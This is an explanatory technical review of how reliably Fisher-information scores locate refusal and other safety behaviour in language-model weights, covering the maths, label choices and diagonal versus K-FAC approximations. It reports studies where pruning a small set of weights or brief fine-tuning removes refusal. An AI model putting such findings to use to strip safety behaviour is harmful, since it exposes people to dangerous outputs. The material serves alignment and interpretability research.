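# How reliable are Fisher-information estimates for locating safety-relevant behavior in a model's weights?

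## What a Fisher score measures and what it is used to claim

Fisher information is a statistical measure of how strongly a model's output probabilities respond to small changes in its parameters. In a language model, the parameters are the weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training that the model uses to turn a prompt into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Safety researchers compute Fisher information on prompts that bring out a particular behavior, such as refusing to help with a crime, and treat the weights with high Fisher information as the ones responsible for that behavior. They then erase those weights, make edits that avoid them, or keep them fixed during further training.

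A Fisher score has a precise meaning that is narrower than "importance", the word most papers use for it. The derivation shows where the two differ.

### From a small weight change to a Fisher matrix

A model with weights $\theta$ gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ the probability $p_\theta(y|x)$, which is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. The log-probability is the sum of the logarithms of these token probabilities. Its gradient, $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y|x)$, has one entry per weight. Each entry is a slope that measures how fast the log-probability changes as that weight increases and the others stay fixed.

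Write $g$ for this gradient. The Fisher information matrix is the average outer product of $g$ with itself:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot|x)}\left[g\,g^\top\right]$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the product of the slopes for weights $i$ and $j$, averaged first over the responses the model would produce to each prompt and then over prompts. Much applied work uses responses from a dataset instead, and so computes a different matrix, the empirical Fisher.

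What ties this matrix to behavior is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is the average, over outputs drawn from the first distribution, of the log-probability under the first minus the log-probability under the second. It equals zero when the two agree and is positive otherwise. Suppose someone nudges the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta+\Delta$. For a single prompt the divergence between the model before and after is

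$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[\log p_\theta(y|x) - \log p_{\theta+\Delta}(y|x)\right]$$

For small $\Delta$ a Taylor expansion approximates the second log-probability. With $g$ as before and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives,

$$\log p_{\theta+\Delta}(y|x) \approx \log p_\theta(y|x) + g^\top\Delta + \tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$$

The constant terms cancel, which leaves $-\mathbb{E}[g]^\top\Delta - \tfrac12\Delta^\top\mathbb{E}[H]\Delta$.

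The first of these terms vanishes. The gradient of a logarithm is $g=\nabla p/p$, so averaging $g$ under $p$ just adds up $\nabla p$ over all possible responses. That sum is the gradient of the total probability, and the total is 1 whatever the weights are. (Another way to see it: the divergence is zero at $\Delta=0$ and cannot go below zero, so it has no slope there.) For the second term, differentiating $\nabla p/p$ once more gives $H = \nabla^2 p/p - gg^\top$. The part with $\nabla^2 p/p$ averages to zero for the same reason as before, so $\mathbb{E}[H] = -\mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$, which is minus the Fisher matrix for that prompt. Averaging over prompts then gives

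$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta$$

with an error of third order in $\Delta$. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, states the same expansion and adds that the second-order term stays the same if the two distributions swap places.

Applying this to safety only requires choosing the prompts. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, average over harmful prompts and call the divergence from the aligned model a "safety-deviation loss". Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, apply the same method to any "alignment skill", under the idealized assumption that the starting model already responds exactly as the skill requires. Both groups use half of $\Delta^\top F\Delta$ to predict the damage from a small weight change, and both argue that a few directions in weight space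 account for most of that damage.

Even without any approximation, the divergence on harmful prompts reflects every change in the distribution of responses. $F$ is therefore sensitive to changes that make the model refuse in different words or more firmly, as well as to a loss of refusal.

### One score per weight

A model with 7 billion weights has a Fisher matrix with about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, which nobody can store. The cheapest way out keeps the diagonal, one entry for each weight:

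$$F_{ii} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot|x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y|x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

This average squared slope is the Fisher score of weight $i$. The approximate divergence reduces to $\tfrac12\sum_i F_{ii}\Delta_i^2$, which is correct to second order when a single weight changes but can be wrong when several change together. For example, if two weights affect the output only through their sum, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount changes nothing, yet the diagonal formula predicts a change. Raising both by that amount has twice the effect the formula predicts. Richer approximations such as K-FAC keep part of the interaction between weights.

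van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, calls the diagonal entries a sensible proxy for a weight's importance because they measure how much the network's output would change under small changes to that weight. If a small change to a weight alters the outputs on old data, the weight must play some part in producing them. A low score is harder to interpret, and so is the size of a high one.

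### The behaviors and the uses

Three kinds of behavior count as safety-relevant here. The most studied is refusal, which means declining a harmful request. Researchers usually measure its failure by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. The second is producing hazardous knowledge, information that would help someone do things like build a weapon or break into a computer system. The worry is that the model can produce it at all, however often it declines. The third is reciting memorized private data, which is training text about real people. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, test recitation by giving a model the first 64 tokens of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues with the next 48 when it always picks the most likely token.

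Unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The forget set is the data to remove, and the retain set is the data on which the model should stay as it was. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, compute Fisher scores on the forget set and on the whole training set, then shrink the weights that matter disproportionately to the forget set. They worked with image classifiers and had privacy law in mind. A model may still recognize that a photograph shows a person, but it should no longer be able to tell who the person is. *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out that, in practice, such methods compute the diagonal as squared gradients of the loss. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026)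 includes the dampening method in its comparison and scores weights this way.

Editing changes a model's weights directly to alter what it knows or recites. Merullo and colleagues use K-FAC to sort directions in weight space by curvature (sensitivity of the loss) on general training text. They then delete the low-curvature directions, which the model uses more heavily for memorized passages than for ordinary text. *CrispEdit* (2026) also uses K-FAC, but it makes new edits in the low-curvature directions because changes there should leave the model's other abilities intact. The two approaches are compatible, since a direction can have little effect on average and still matter for a few specific passages. A low score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what data it was computed on.

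The third use is regularized fine-tuning, which trains a model on new data and adds a penalty for disturbing what it could already do. The original method is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. It minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_{ii}\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

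where $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ after the old training, $F_{ii}$ is its Fisher score on the old data and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. Each weight hangs on a spring whose stiffness is its score. Apart from $\lambda$, the penalty is the diagonal approximation to the KL divergence from above, so EWC charges the model for the estimated drift in its old outputs.

Safety researchers have adopted the idea, often for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a lightweight form of fine-tuning that freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains a small addition $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) adds a Fisher penalty to protect refusal behavior. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses an empirical Fisher matrix to find LoRA directions "encoding safety" and keeps updates for new tasks largely out of them.

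Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested whether Fisher scores identify the weights that matter, a check that few later papers repeat. They trained an agent on a single Atari game, added random noise to its weights and measured how well it played. Noise that went mostly into weights with low Fisher scores did less harm than the same amount spread evenly, so the ranking was informative. But noise added only where the Fisher estimate predicted no effect did as much harm as the noise that went mostly into low-scoring weights. They took this to mean that the method is over-confident that certain weights are unimportant. The test used a small game-playing network and did not directly examine refusal in a language model, but it gives some reason to trust a high score more than a near-zero one.

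### Three meanings of "the behavior lives here"

"Encoding safety" is a stronger phrase than "sensitive on safety data". Papers in this area slide between the two easily, and the claim that a behavior depends on a particular, limited set of weights, known as localization, can mean at least three things:

- Sensitivity: small changes to these weights alter the behavior.
- Necessity: the behavior fails without these weights.
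- Specificity: these weights serve little else.

A Fisher score directly measures only sensitivity. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar idea when it calls a parameter more safety-critical if intervening on it changes safety more. However, its score, which multiplies a gradient of measured safety by the expected variation of the weight, is not a Fisher score.

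Whether a weight is necessary depends on what happens when it is deleted, and deletion is rarely a small change. Deleting weight $i$ means setting $\Delta_i=-\theta_i$, for which the diagonal formula predicts a divergence of $\tfrac12F_{ii}\theta_i^2$. Deleting a weight whose value is near zero therefore has almost no effect, even if its score is high. Deleting a large weight is a change far outside the range where the formula holds.

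A Fisher score can badly underestimate the effect of deleting a weight, as a toy model shows. Suppose a model has one weight $w$ and refuses with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-w})$, complying otherwise. The Fisher score of $w$ is $p(1-p)$, which shrinks as refusal becomes more firmly established, from 0.25 when the model refuses half the time to about 0.01 when it refuses 99% of the time. Yet the 99% refusal rate depends entirely on $w$, because setting $w$ to zero returns the rate to 50%. The quadratic formula predicts a divergence of about 0.10 for that deletion, while the true value is about 0.64.

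Something similar may happen in real models. Guo and colleagues measured the largest eigenvalue of the empirical Fisher on harmful prompts in each block, which gives the curvature in the most sensitive direction. After safety training, it was lower by roughly two orders of magnitude through most of their Llama model. They describe the resulting geometry as flatter and more stable. Yet fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate from 0% to 59.6% in a Llama model they had trained on about 10,000 safety examples. They attribute this to high curvature returning in the last layers. Low curvature at the starting weights also could not guarantee that the model would stay safe after a weight change as large as the one fine-tuning made.

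Ablation directly tests whether a weight or component is necessary for a behavior by removing it, or setting it to a neutral value, and measuring how the behavior changes. Testing billions of weights one at a time is impractical, so researchers use scores from pruning, the practice of shrinking networks by deleting weights. The SNIP score is the absolute value of a weight times its loss gradient, $|W_{ij}\cdot\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial W_{ij}|$, averaged over examples. It estimates, to first order, how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. The Wanda score, $|W_{ij}|$ times the norm of the activations that enter the weight, estimates the effect of removing the weight on the layer's output and requires no gradient. Both scores include the size of the weight, which a Fisher score leaves out.

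In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) used these two scores, and no Fisher scores, on Llama-2 chat models. They zeroed the weights that ranked high on refusals but not on ordinary instructions, about 3% of all weights. The attack success rate rose from 0 to over 90%, while general ability mostly held up. This is evidence that those weights are necessary for refusal and fairly specific to it. But when they froze those weights and fine-tuned the rest, the model remained vulnerable to all but minor modifications, so an attacker could break refusal without changing the weights identified as safety-critical.

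A high Fisher score on harmful prompts is not enough to show that a weight is specific to safety; the score must be compared with the weight's score on other data. Wei and colleagues point out that to refuse a request for five steps to commit fraud, a model must first understand that someone is asking for steps and that fraud is illegal. Weights involved in this understanding can score high on refusal data and on nearly everything else. Foster and colleagues describe the same problem in unlearning. They argue that deleting every weight with a nonzero score on the forget set would wreck performance on the retain set, because most weights probably score above zero and the two sets share many important ones. They therefore use a ratio of two scores.

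Some studies make claims that a Fisher score alone can't support, and they back them with other evidence. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) says that its experiments locate where a model stores safety-relevant information. The experiments transplant weights and don't use Fisher scores. The refusal behavior that transferred depended mainly on the feed-forward layers, and layers 8 to 11 repeatedly stood out. Guo and colleagues follow their Fisher map with activation patching, which copies internal activations from one model into another on the same prompt. Copying the final layer's state from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusal words, and the reverse copy eliminated that preference. Unlike the Fisher map, patching is a causal test. But it is a lenient test at the final layer, because the model's output depends on little besides that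 layer's state, so a figure near 100% was close to guaranteed.

### What a safety region would have to satisfy

*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) sets three criteria for the loosely used term "safety region". Reliability requires that modifying or constraining the region (ablating it, scaling it, or freezing it during harmful fine-tuning) correspondingly changes how the model responds to safety-related questions. Locality requires that doing so leaves the model's other abilities unchanged. Convergent identifiability requires that different safety datasets, even ones that cover different categories of harm, lead to the same region.

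Reliability corresponds to sensitivity or necessity, depending on the intervention, and locality is close to specificity. Convergent identifiability is a separate requirement, and Li and colleagues say earlier work had not verified it. They tested it on four methods, including SNIP and Wanda scores but not Fisher scores, and found only low to moderate overlap between the regions identified using different datasets.

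The criterion is strict. Refusing to help with drug synthesis and refusing to help with hacking might use somewhat different weights. If so, imperfect overlap is correct because there is no single safety region to find. Li and colleagues present their results as a diagnosis of consistency and say that the results do not negate what the methods have achieved in particular settings. The same question applies to Fisher scores because the formula averages over prompts. Two teams with different harmful prompts can each compute the scores correctly and get different results for the same model.

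## Choosing the labels: true, sampled and empirical Fisher

Two teams that agree on the prompts can still compute different scores for the same weight. Fisher information is defined as an average over every response the model might give, and nobody can compute that average in full for a language model. Researchers approximate it in different ways, often without reporting which they used. Van de Ven points out that papers using EWC rarely describe how they compute it, even though the implementations found online differ. He compares five versions.

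### Five formulas for one score

A label here is the output at which one takes the gradient. For an image classifier it is a class, and for a language model it is a response or a single next token. Write $s_i(x,y)=\partial\log p_\theta(y|x)/\partial\theta_i$ for the slope of weight $i$. With $N$ examples, the five versions are:

| Version | Score of weight $i$ |
|---|---|
| Exact | $\frac1N\sum_x\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,s_i(x,y)^2$ |
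| Exact on a subset | the same average over $n$ randomly chosen examples |
| Sampled labels | $\frac1N\sum_x s_i(x,\hat y_x)^2$, with one $\hat y_x$ drawn from $p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ |
| Dataset labels (empirical Fisher) | $\frac1N\sum_{(x,y)} s_i(x,y)^2$ |
| Squared batch gradients | $\frac1M\sum_B\big(\sum_{(x,y)\in B}s_i(x,y)\big)^2$, over $M$ batches $B$ |

The first three estimate the true Fisher. Computing it exactly takes one gradient, and therefore one backward pass, for every possible label, which is easy with two classes and infeasible with a large vocabulary. In *Complete-SVD*, a study of language-model compression, Kalle, Ouerfelli and colleagues (2026) estimate that covering every vocabulary entry at every position would take tens of millions of backward passes per sequence for Llama 2-7B. Even that would cover only the next token at each position of a given text, not every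 response the model could write.

Sampling replaces the sum over labels with a single draw from the model, which gives an unbiased estimate, meaning one that is right on average. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) note in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that this takes no more computation than using the dataset's label. Sampling whole responses does take extra computation, because the model has to write each response first.

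Squared batch gradients are a different quantity from the empirical Fisher, although they look like a small variation on it. Van de Ven suspects that people began using them because PyTorch returns one combined gradient for a batch, so squaring each example's gradient requires processing the examples one at a time. Popular continual-learning libraries square the combined gradient instead, which probably makes this the most common version in that field.

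With two examples whose slopes are $a$ and $b$, the squared sum is $a^2+b^2+2ab$. If $a=1$ and $b=-1$, the separate squares add up to 2 but the squared sum is 0, so a weight that matters to both examples looks irrelevant. If a batch holds $m$ independent examples whose slopes have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then on average the squared sum is $m\sigma^2+m^2\mu^2$ and the separate squares add up to $m\sigma^2+m\mu^2$. The two averages are equal only when $\mu=0$ or the batch holds a single example.

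Labels drawn from the model guarantee a zero mean, for the same reason that the first-order term vanished from the KL expansion. Squaring batch gradients is then legitimate up to a known scale factor, as Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fishers for Free?*, drawing on earlier work. It is noisier, though, because a thousand examples in batches of a hundred leave only ten squares to average. Dataset labels give no such guarantee. When the mean is not zero, large batches push the score toward the squared average gradient, which reflects how strongly further training on those labels would push on the weight. (The unlearning method VILA includes a correction for a non-zero mean.)

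Language models raise the same issue within a single example, because a response is itself a batch of tokens. *MixSD* (2026), a study of adding knowledge to language models, processed 979 benchmark questions one at a time. For each question, it summed the log-probabilities of the reference answer's tokens, took the gradient of the sum, converted it to 32-bit precision so that small squares would not round to zero, and squared it. This matches the definition of the Fisher score when the whole response counts as one output. Squaring each token's gradient separately would give a different empirical score from the same data. When responses are sampled from the model, the two methods agree on average because the cross terms between tokens have an expected value of zero.

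### What the label does to a firm refusal

The one-weight model from the previous section shows how much can depend on the label. When it refuses with probability $p=0.99$, the two possible slopes are

$$s(\text{refuse}) = 1-p = 0.01,\qquad s(\text{comply}) = -p = -0.99$$

The true Fisher score weights the two squares by how often the model produces each outcome:

$$0.99\times0.01^2 + 0.01\times0.99^2 = 0.0099$$

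The empirical score is 0.0001 if the dataset's label is the refusal and 0.9801 if it is compliance. The first is about 99 times smaller than the true score, and the second is about 99 times larger. The gap is this large because 99% of the true score comes from the compliant answer, which the model gives only 1% of the time.

If a well-aligned model is scored on its own refusals, the empirical Fisher will tend to make few of its weights look important for refusing. When the model refuses with probability $p$, the empirical score is $(1-p)^2$, while the true score is $p(1-p)$. The ratio of the true score to the empirical one grows as refusal becomes more certain, reaching 999 at $p=0.999$.

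The shrinkage is uneven, so it can change the ranking of the scores, which is all that a mask depends on. Take nine prompts that the model refuses 99% of the time and one that it refuses half the time, and suppose that each prompt relies on a different weight. The borderline prompt supplies about 74% of the total true score and 99.6% of the total empirical score. As the threshold for inclusion is lowered, a mask built from refusal labels would include the weight behind the borderline refusal long before the weights behind the nine firm ones.

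Real refusals are longer than one token, and their wording also affects the estimate. If another model or a human wrote the refusals used as labels, the model under study may give many of their tokens low probability even though it would certainly have refused. The slopes are then large, but they partly measure the weights' influence on phrasing.

Having the model write its own refusals gives an estimate of the true Fisher only if it samples them instead of always picking the most likely token. Kunstner and colleagues describe implementations that use the model's most likely output as the label, which lowers the variance but introduces a bias. For regression with squared error, the gradient at the most likely output is always zero, so the estimate is zero too. In the refusal example, the most likely output is always the refusal, so the score is 0.0001 on every prompt.

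Sampling works poorly when the informative outcome is rare. With 100 prompts at $p=0.99$, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no compliant responses, in which case the sampled estimate equals the empirical one. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true score would take about 9,700 draws. Exact computation avoids the problem in the toy model, where it needs only two gradients. For a language model, the practical equivalent is to draw many labels per prompt, or to include some compliant responses in the average, weighted by their low probability.

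Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, found the same shrinkage in trained image classifiers. For a final-layer weight that feeds the output for class $k$, the empirical score is the average of $(p_k-y_k)^2$ times the weight's squared input, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. When the model confidently predicts the correct class, $(p_k-y_k)^2$ is small for every $k$. Liu and Chang plotted the scores for all the training images of one class in the image dataset CIFAR-100, and the map was nearly blank.

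To remedy this, they flip the sign of the logits, the raw outputs that softmax turns into probabilities, while computing the scores. The correct answer then looks improbable and its gradient is large. (In the refusal example this gives 0.9801, the same as a compliance label.) In one sequence of tasks on a subset of ImageNet, final accuracy rose from 5.76% with ordinary EWC to 58.94% with the flipped scores. In a vision-language model, forgetting of one earlier task fell from 90.66% to 27.48%. These large effects suggest that dataset labels can leave crucial weights almost unprotected. They don't make the flipped score a better estimate of Fisher information, and some of the gain may come from a stronger penalty, which a larger $\lambda$ would also provide.

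The true Fisher also shrinks, but more slowly. *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds* (2025) reports exact diagonal values for DistilBERT, a small language model, on text classification. The classification head had the largest values of any component at random initialization but comparatively small ones after fine-tuning, even though every prediction still passes through it.

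The choice of labels could also explain some of the flattening that Guo and colleagues measured after safety training. If the labels were safe responses, training would have made them more probable, which by itself lowers the score. In the toy model, going from 90% to 99% refusal cuts the empirical score 100-fold and the true score about ninefold. The same caution applies to the safety directions that *SafeAnchor* derives from the empirical Fisher.

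### The case against dataset labels

Kunstner and colleagues argue more generally that the empirical Fisher does not usually capture curvature, meaning the second derivatives of the loss, which are collected in a matrix called the Hessian. They object to the habit of substituting the empirical Fisher for the true Fisher in natural gradient descent, a training method that multiplies each gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix.

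For a model that ends in a softmax, the contribution of one input to the Fisher matrix is

$$J^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\right)J$$

where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $J$ holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. The matrix in the middle is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the logits, and it is the same whichever label is correct. That makes the Fisher matrix a sound approximation to the Hessian. The error shrinks as the model fits the data better and vanishes if the fit is perfect.

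The empirical Fisher has a different matrix in the middle, $(p-e_y)(p-e_y)^\top$, where $e_y$ is a vector with a 1 at the label and zeros elsewhere. This matrix is a first derivative multiplied by itself. Its average over labels drawn from the model is $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$, but for a single dataset label it can be far from that average. It also measures changes only in the log-probability of the observed token, as Kalle and colleagues note. In the refusal example, the second derivative of the loss is 0.0099 under either label, and neither empirical value is close to that.

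The problem is even plainer in regression with squared error, where the empirical Fisher weights each example by its squared residual, the squared difference between prediction and target. Badly fitted examples dominate it, and it goes to zero as the fit becomes perfect, while the curvature of the loss does not. On simple regression and classification problems, Kunstner and colleagues found cases where updates based on the empirical Fisher and the true Fisher pointed in almost opposite directions.

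Van de Ven attributes a standard defense of using dataset labels to Chaudhry and colleagues. At a good optimum, the model's output distribution approaches the distribution that produced the data, so a dataset label is nearly as good as a sample from the model. Kunstner and colleagues accept this if some setting of the weights reproduces the true label distribution and there is enough data, relative to the model's capacity, to find that setting.

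The empirical Fisher can be far from the true Fisher even when a model is near a minimum and classifies accurately. In logistic regressions fitted to 1,000 artificial data points, the two matched when the model's assumptions held, but the empirical Fisher could be badly wrong at the minimum when they didn't. The models with false assumptions still classified at least 85% of points correctly, compared with 73% for the model whose assumptions held. The empirical Fisher is also often unreliable for large neural networks, because they can fit their training data almost perfectly, which drives the individual gradients it is computed from toward zero.

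How well the defense works for a language model probably depends on the text. Pretraining uses a large amount of ordinary prose, where the next word is often uncertain, so the model's predictions there may resemble the data's distribution fairly well. Refusals are a much less favorable case. Safety training often uses a small set of examples with one approved response each, and it may reward the model for safe behavior instead of teaching it to match a distribution of responses. There is then little reason to expect the labels in a safety dataset to resemble samples from the model.

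Kalle and colleagues provide the most direct test on current language models. They compressed models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by replacing each weight matrix with a product of smaller ones, using a Fisher matrix to decide which errors mattered most. The KFAC-SVD method uses the empirical Fisher, and KL-SVD uses an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher. Both use K-FAC factors, so the comparison does not test single-weight scores. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better.

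With the compressed layers of Llama 3-8B cut to 70% of their original size, perplexity on WikiText-2, the text used to compute the matrices, was 19.4 with the empirical Fisher and 16.0 with the true Fisher. On Penn Treebank, a different collection of text, it was 253.5 with the empirical Fisher and 172.7 with the true Fisher. The empirical figures come from an earlier paper, but Kalle and colleagues' own runs with another way of dividing the compression among layers also gave lower perplexity with the true Fisher (117.5 against 162.5 on Penn Treebank).

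The advantage did not hold in every case. At 90% of the original size, the gaps were mostly small and sometimes favored the empirical Fisher. At 70%, the empirical Fisher did better on WikiText-2 for Mistral-7B, 9.3 against 10.3. The labels were also not the only difference between the methods, since KL-SVD uses many backward passes per sequence and KFAC-SVD needs one. The choice of labels mattered most when the change to the weights was severe, which is roughly what the derivation would suggest.

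Sampling the labels doesn't always give the best approximation either. *An Improved Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2024) fine-tuned T5-base, an older language model, on language-understanding tasks and compared several approximations with exact natural-gradient updates. The empirical Fisher approximated them poorly. A version that corrects how the empirical Fisher scales each example's contribution came closer than either the plain version or the sampled Fisher, which takes more computation.

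Natural gradient descent inverts the matrix, which magnifies errors in small entries. Ranking weights to build a mask requires no inversion, which may be why the empirical Fisher remains popular for scoring weights. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) mentions the warning from Kunstner and colleagues and still calls the approximation practical. But Kunstner and colleagues worry more about using the empirical Fisher to study networks than about using it to train them. A poor training method produces visibly poor results, while a misleading map of a network may lead to a wrong conclusion that goes unnoticed.

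### How much the choice changes results

van de Ven measured what each of the five versions does to EWC. He split two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), into five tasks of two classes each and trained a network on the tasks in turn. For MNIST he used a small fully connected network, and for CIFAR-10 a reduced version of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, without pretraining. He tried a wide range of penalty strengths and repeated every run with 30 random seeds. The table gives final accuracy at the best penalty strength, with standard errors for CIFAR-10.

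| Version | Split MNIST (%) | Split CIFAR-10 (%) | Training time, CIFAR-10 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.12 | 84.91 ± 0.65 | 972 |
| Exact, 500 examples | 98.93 | 84.57 ± 0.72 | 668 |
| Sampled labels | 99.12 | 83.77 ± 0.72 | 817 |
| Dataset labels | 99.12 | 83.28 ± 0.77 | 817 |
| Squared batch gradients | 99.11 | 83.38 ± 0.66 | 667 |
| No penalty | 85.41 | 69.53 ± 1.34 | 627 |

On CIFAR-10, every version of the penalty gained about 14 points or more over no penalty, and the choice of version changed the result by less than 2 points. Van de Ven considers the advantage of exact computation substantial and the gap between sampled and dataset labels inconclusive. Even the evidence for exact computation is not overwhelming, since its 1.6-point lead over dataset labels is about 1.6 standard errors, assuming the runs are independent.

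The best penalty strength varied far more than the best accuracy. On MNIST, the best $\lambda$ was orders of magnitude larger for squared batch gradients than for exact scores. Averaging the loss over a batch of 128, as code usually does, could explain a factor of about 128, and confident predictions would shrink the dataset-label scores further. So copying a penalty strength from a paper with a different implementation may result in almost no protection, or in a model that can barely learn. Copying a fixed score threshold for a mask carries the same risk.

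van de Ven recommends that researchers report how they compute the Fisher and, if computing time is short, use fewer examples before they approximate the labels. In his test, exact scores on 500 images took almost the same time as batched scores on all of them and did slightly better. The advice is harder to follow with a language model, whose vocabulary is tens of thousands of times larger than his two classes. And these small image models learned to classify, so the experiment gives no direct measure of how labels affect a map of refusal.

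Li, Dangel and colleagues tested a still cruder shortcut on a wider range of models. Adam, the usual optimizer for training neural networks, keeps a running average of squared gradients for every weight:

$$v_t = \alpha\,v_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\bar g_t^{\,2}$$

where $\bar g_t$ is the average gradient of the batch at step $t$ and $\alpha$ is close to 1. Since training produces this record anyway, they asked whether it could stand in for a Fisher diagonal that would otherwise take anywhere from a few seconds to about 14 hours to compute in their experiments. It differs from the true Fisher in three ways: it uses dataset labels, it squares batch gradients, and it mixes in gradients from earlier versions of the weights. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025), a tutorial, likewise describes the record as motivated by the empirical Fisher diagonal but not equivalent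 to it.

Across six settings, the recycled record usually did about as well as the Fisher diagonal. When each was used to choose which 0.5% of BERT-Large's weights should keep their fine-tuned values, average scores on language tasks were 82.4 with the Fisher diagonal, 82.3 with the recycled record and 73.2 with a random choice. When 75% of an image classifier was pruned, accuracy was 64.8% with the Fisher diagonal, 63.9% with the recycled record and 58.8% with a random choice. Results were less stable for merging eight fine-tuned language models. With fully trained models, the recycled record scored 58.0 and the Fisher diagonal 53.6. With the checkpoints that had scored best individually, the recycled record scored 55.1 and the Fisher diagonal 59.0.

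In these experiments, "the Fisher" always means the diagonal of the empirical Fisher. The results therefore show that a rough approximation of the empirical Fisher can give similar results, but they do not establish whether the approximation or the empirical Fisher resembles the true Fisher.

In their EWC test, on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, accuracy was 75.96% with the Fisher diagonal, 75.30% with the recycled record and 61.82% for the baseline. The paper describes the baseline as training without regularization in the setup, but as a penalty that weights every parameter equally in the discussion of results. An equal penalty would be the more informative comparison, because it separates the benefit of knowing which weights matter from the benefit of staying close to the old ones. If the baseline had no penalty, the 14-point gain could come from either. Without rescaling, the recycled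 record reached only 61.53%, which again shows how much EWC depends on the overall size of the scores.

A more basic limitation for mapping refusal is that the recycled record reflects whatever data the model was last training on. Researchers can't compute it afterward on a chosen set of harmful prompts, or on ordinary prompts for comparison. Developers also rarely release it with the weights.

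## Choosing the approximation: diagonal, block-diagonal and K-FAC

The choice of labels determines which Fisher matrix a researcher estimates, but in every case the full matrix is far too large to store. Most safety papers keep only its diagonal. Other approximations also keep some of the interactions between weights, and they need fewer computing resources than one might expect.

### What each approximation leaves out

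The block-diagonal approximation keeps one block of the Fisher matrix per layer, where a layer means a single weight matrix, and sets every other entry to zero. This preserves all interactions between weights in the same layer and drops those between layers. Each block is still impractically large. In Llama 2 7B, for example, each attention matrix is 4096 by 4096, so it has about 16.8 million weights, and its block has an entry for every pair of them.

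K-FAC approximates the layer's block by a product of two much smaller matrices, one $d_{\text{in}} \times d_{\text{in}}$ and the other $d_{\text{out}} \times d_{\text{out}}$, where $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are the layer's numbers of inputs and outputs. This reduces the number of entries from $(d_{\text{in}}d_{\text{out}})^2$ to $d_{\text{in}}^2+d_{\text{out}}^2$, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods. The diagonal has one entry per weight.

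| Approximation | Entries for one 4096 × 4096 layer | Memory at 4 bytes each | Interactions it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full block | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 petabytes | All those within the layer |
| K-FAC | 33.6 million | 134 megabytes | Those that a product of two factors can express |
| Diagonal | 16.8 million | 67 megabytes | None |

K-FAC takes only twice as much storage as the diagonal for a square layer, and about three times as much for the 4096 by 11,008 matrices in the same model's feed-forward layers. Storage is therefore a weak reason to prefer the diagonal. A better reason is that the diagonal gives each weight a score, which a mask requires.

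### When weights change together

Suppose two weights have the Fisher matrix

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.99\\ 0.99 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The predicted divergence is $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$. It is $\tfrac12(1+1+2\times0.99)=1.99$ when both weights rise by 1, and $\tfrac12(1+1-2\times0.99)=0.01$ when one rises by 1 and the other falls by 1. The diagonal formula gives 1 in both cases, which is about half the full formula's value for the first change and 100 times its value for the second.

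The error of the diagonal approximation can grow with the number of weights. If $n$ weights affect the output only through their sum and each has a score of 1, every entry of $F$ is 1. For raising them all by 1, the quadratic estimate is $n^2/2$ with the full matrix but $n/2$ with only the diagonal. With 1,000 such weights, the diagonal estimate is 1,000 times too low. A mask can cover millions of weights, and erasing them changes them all at once.

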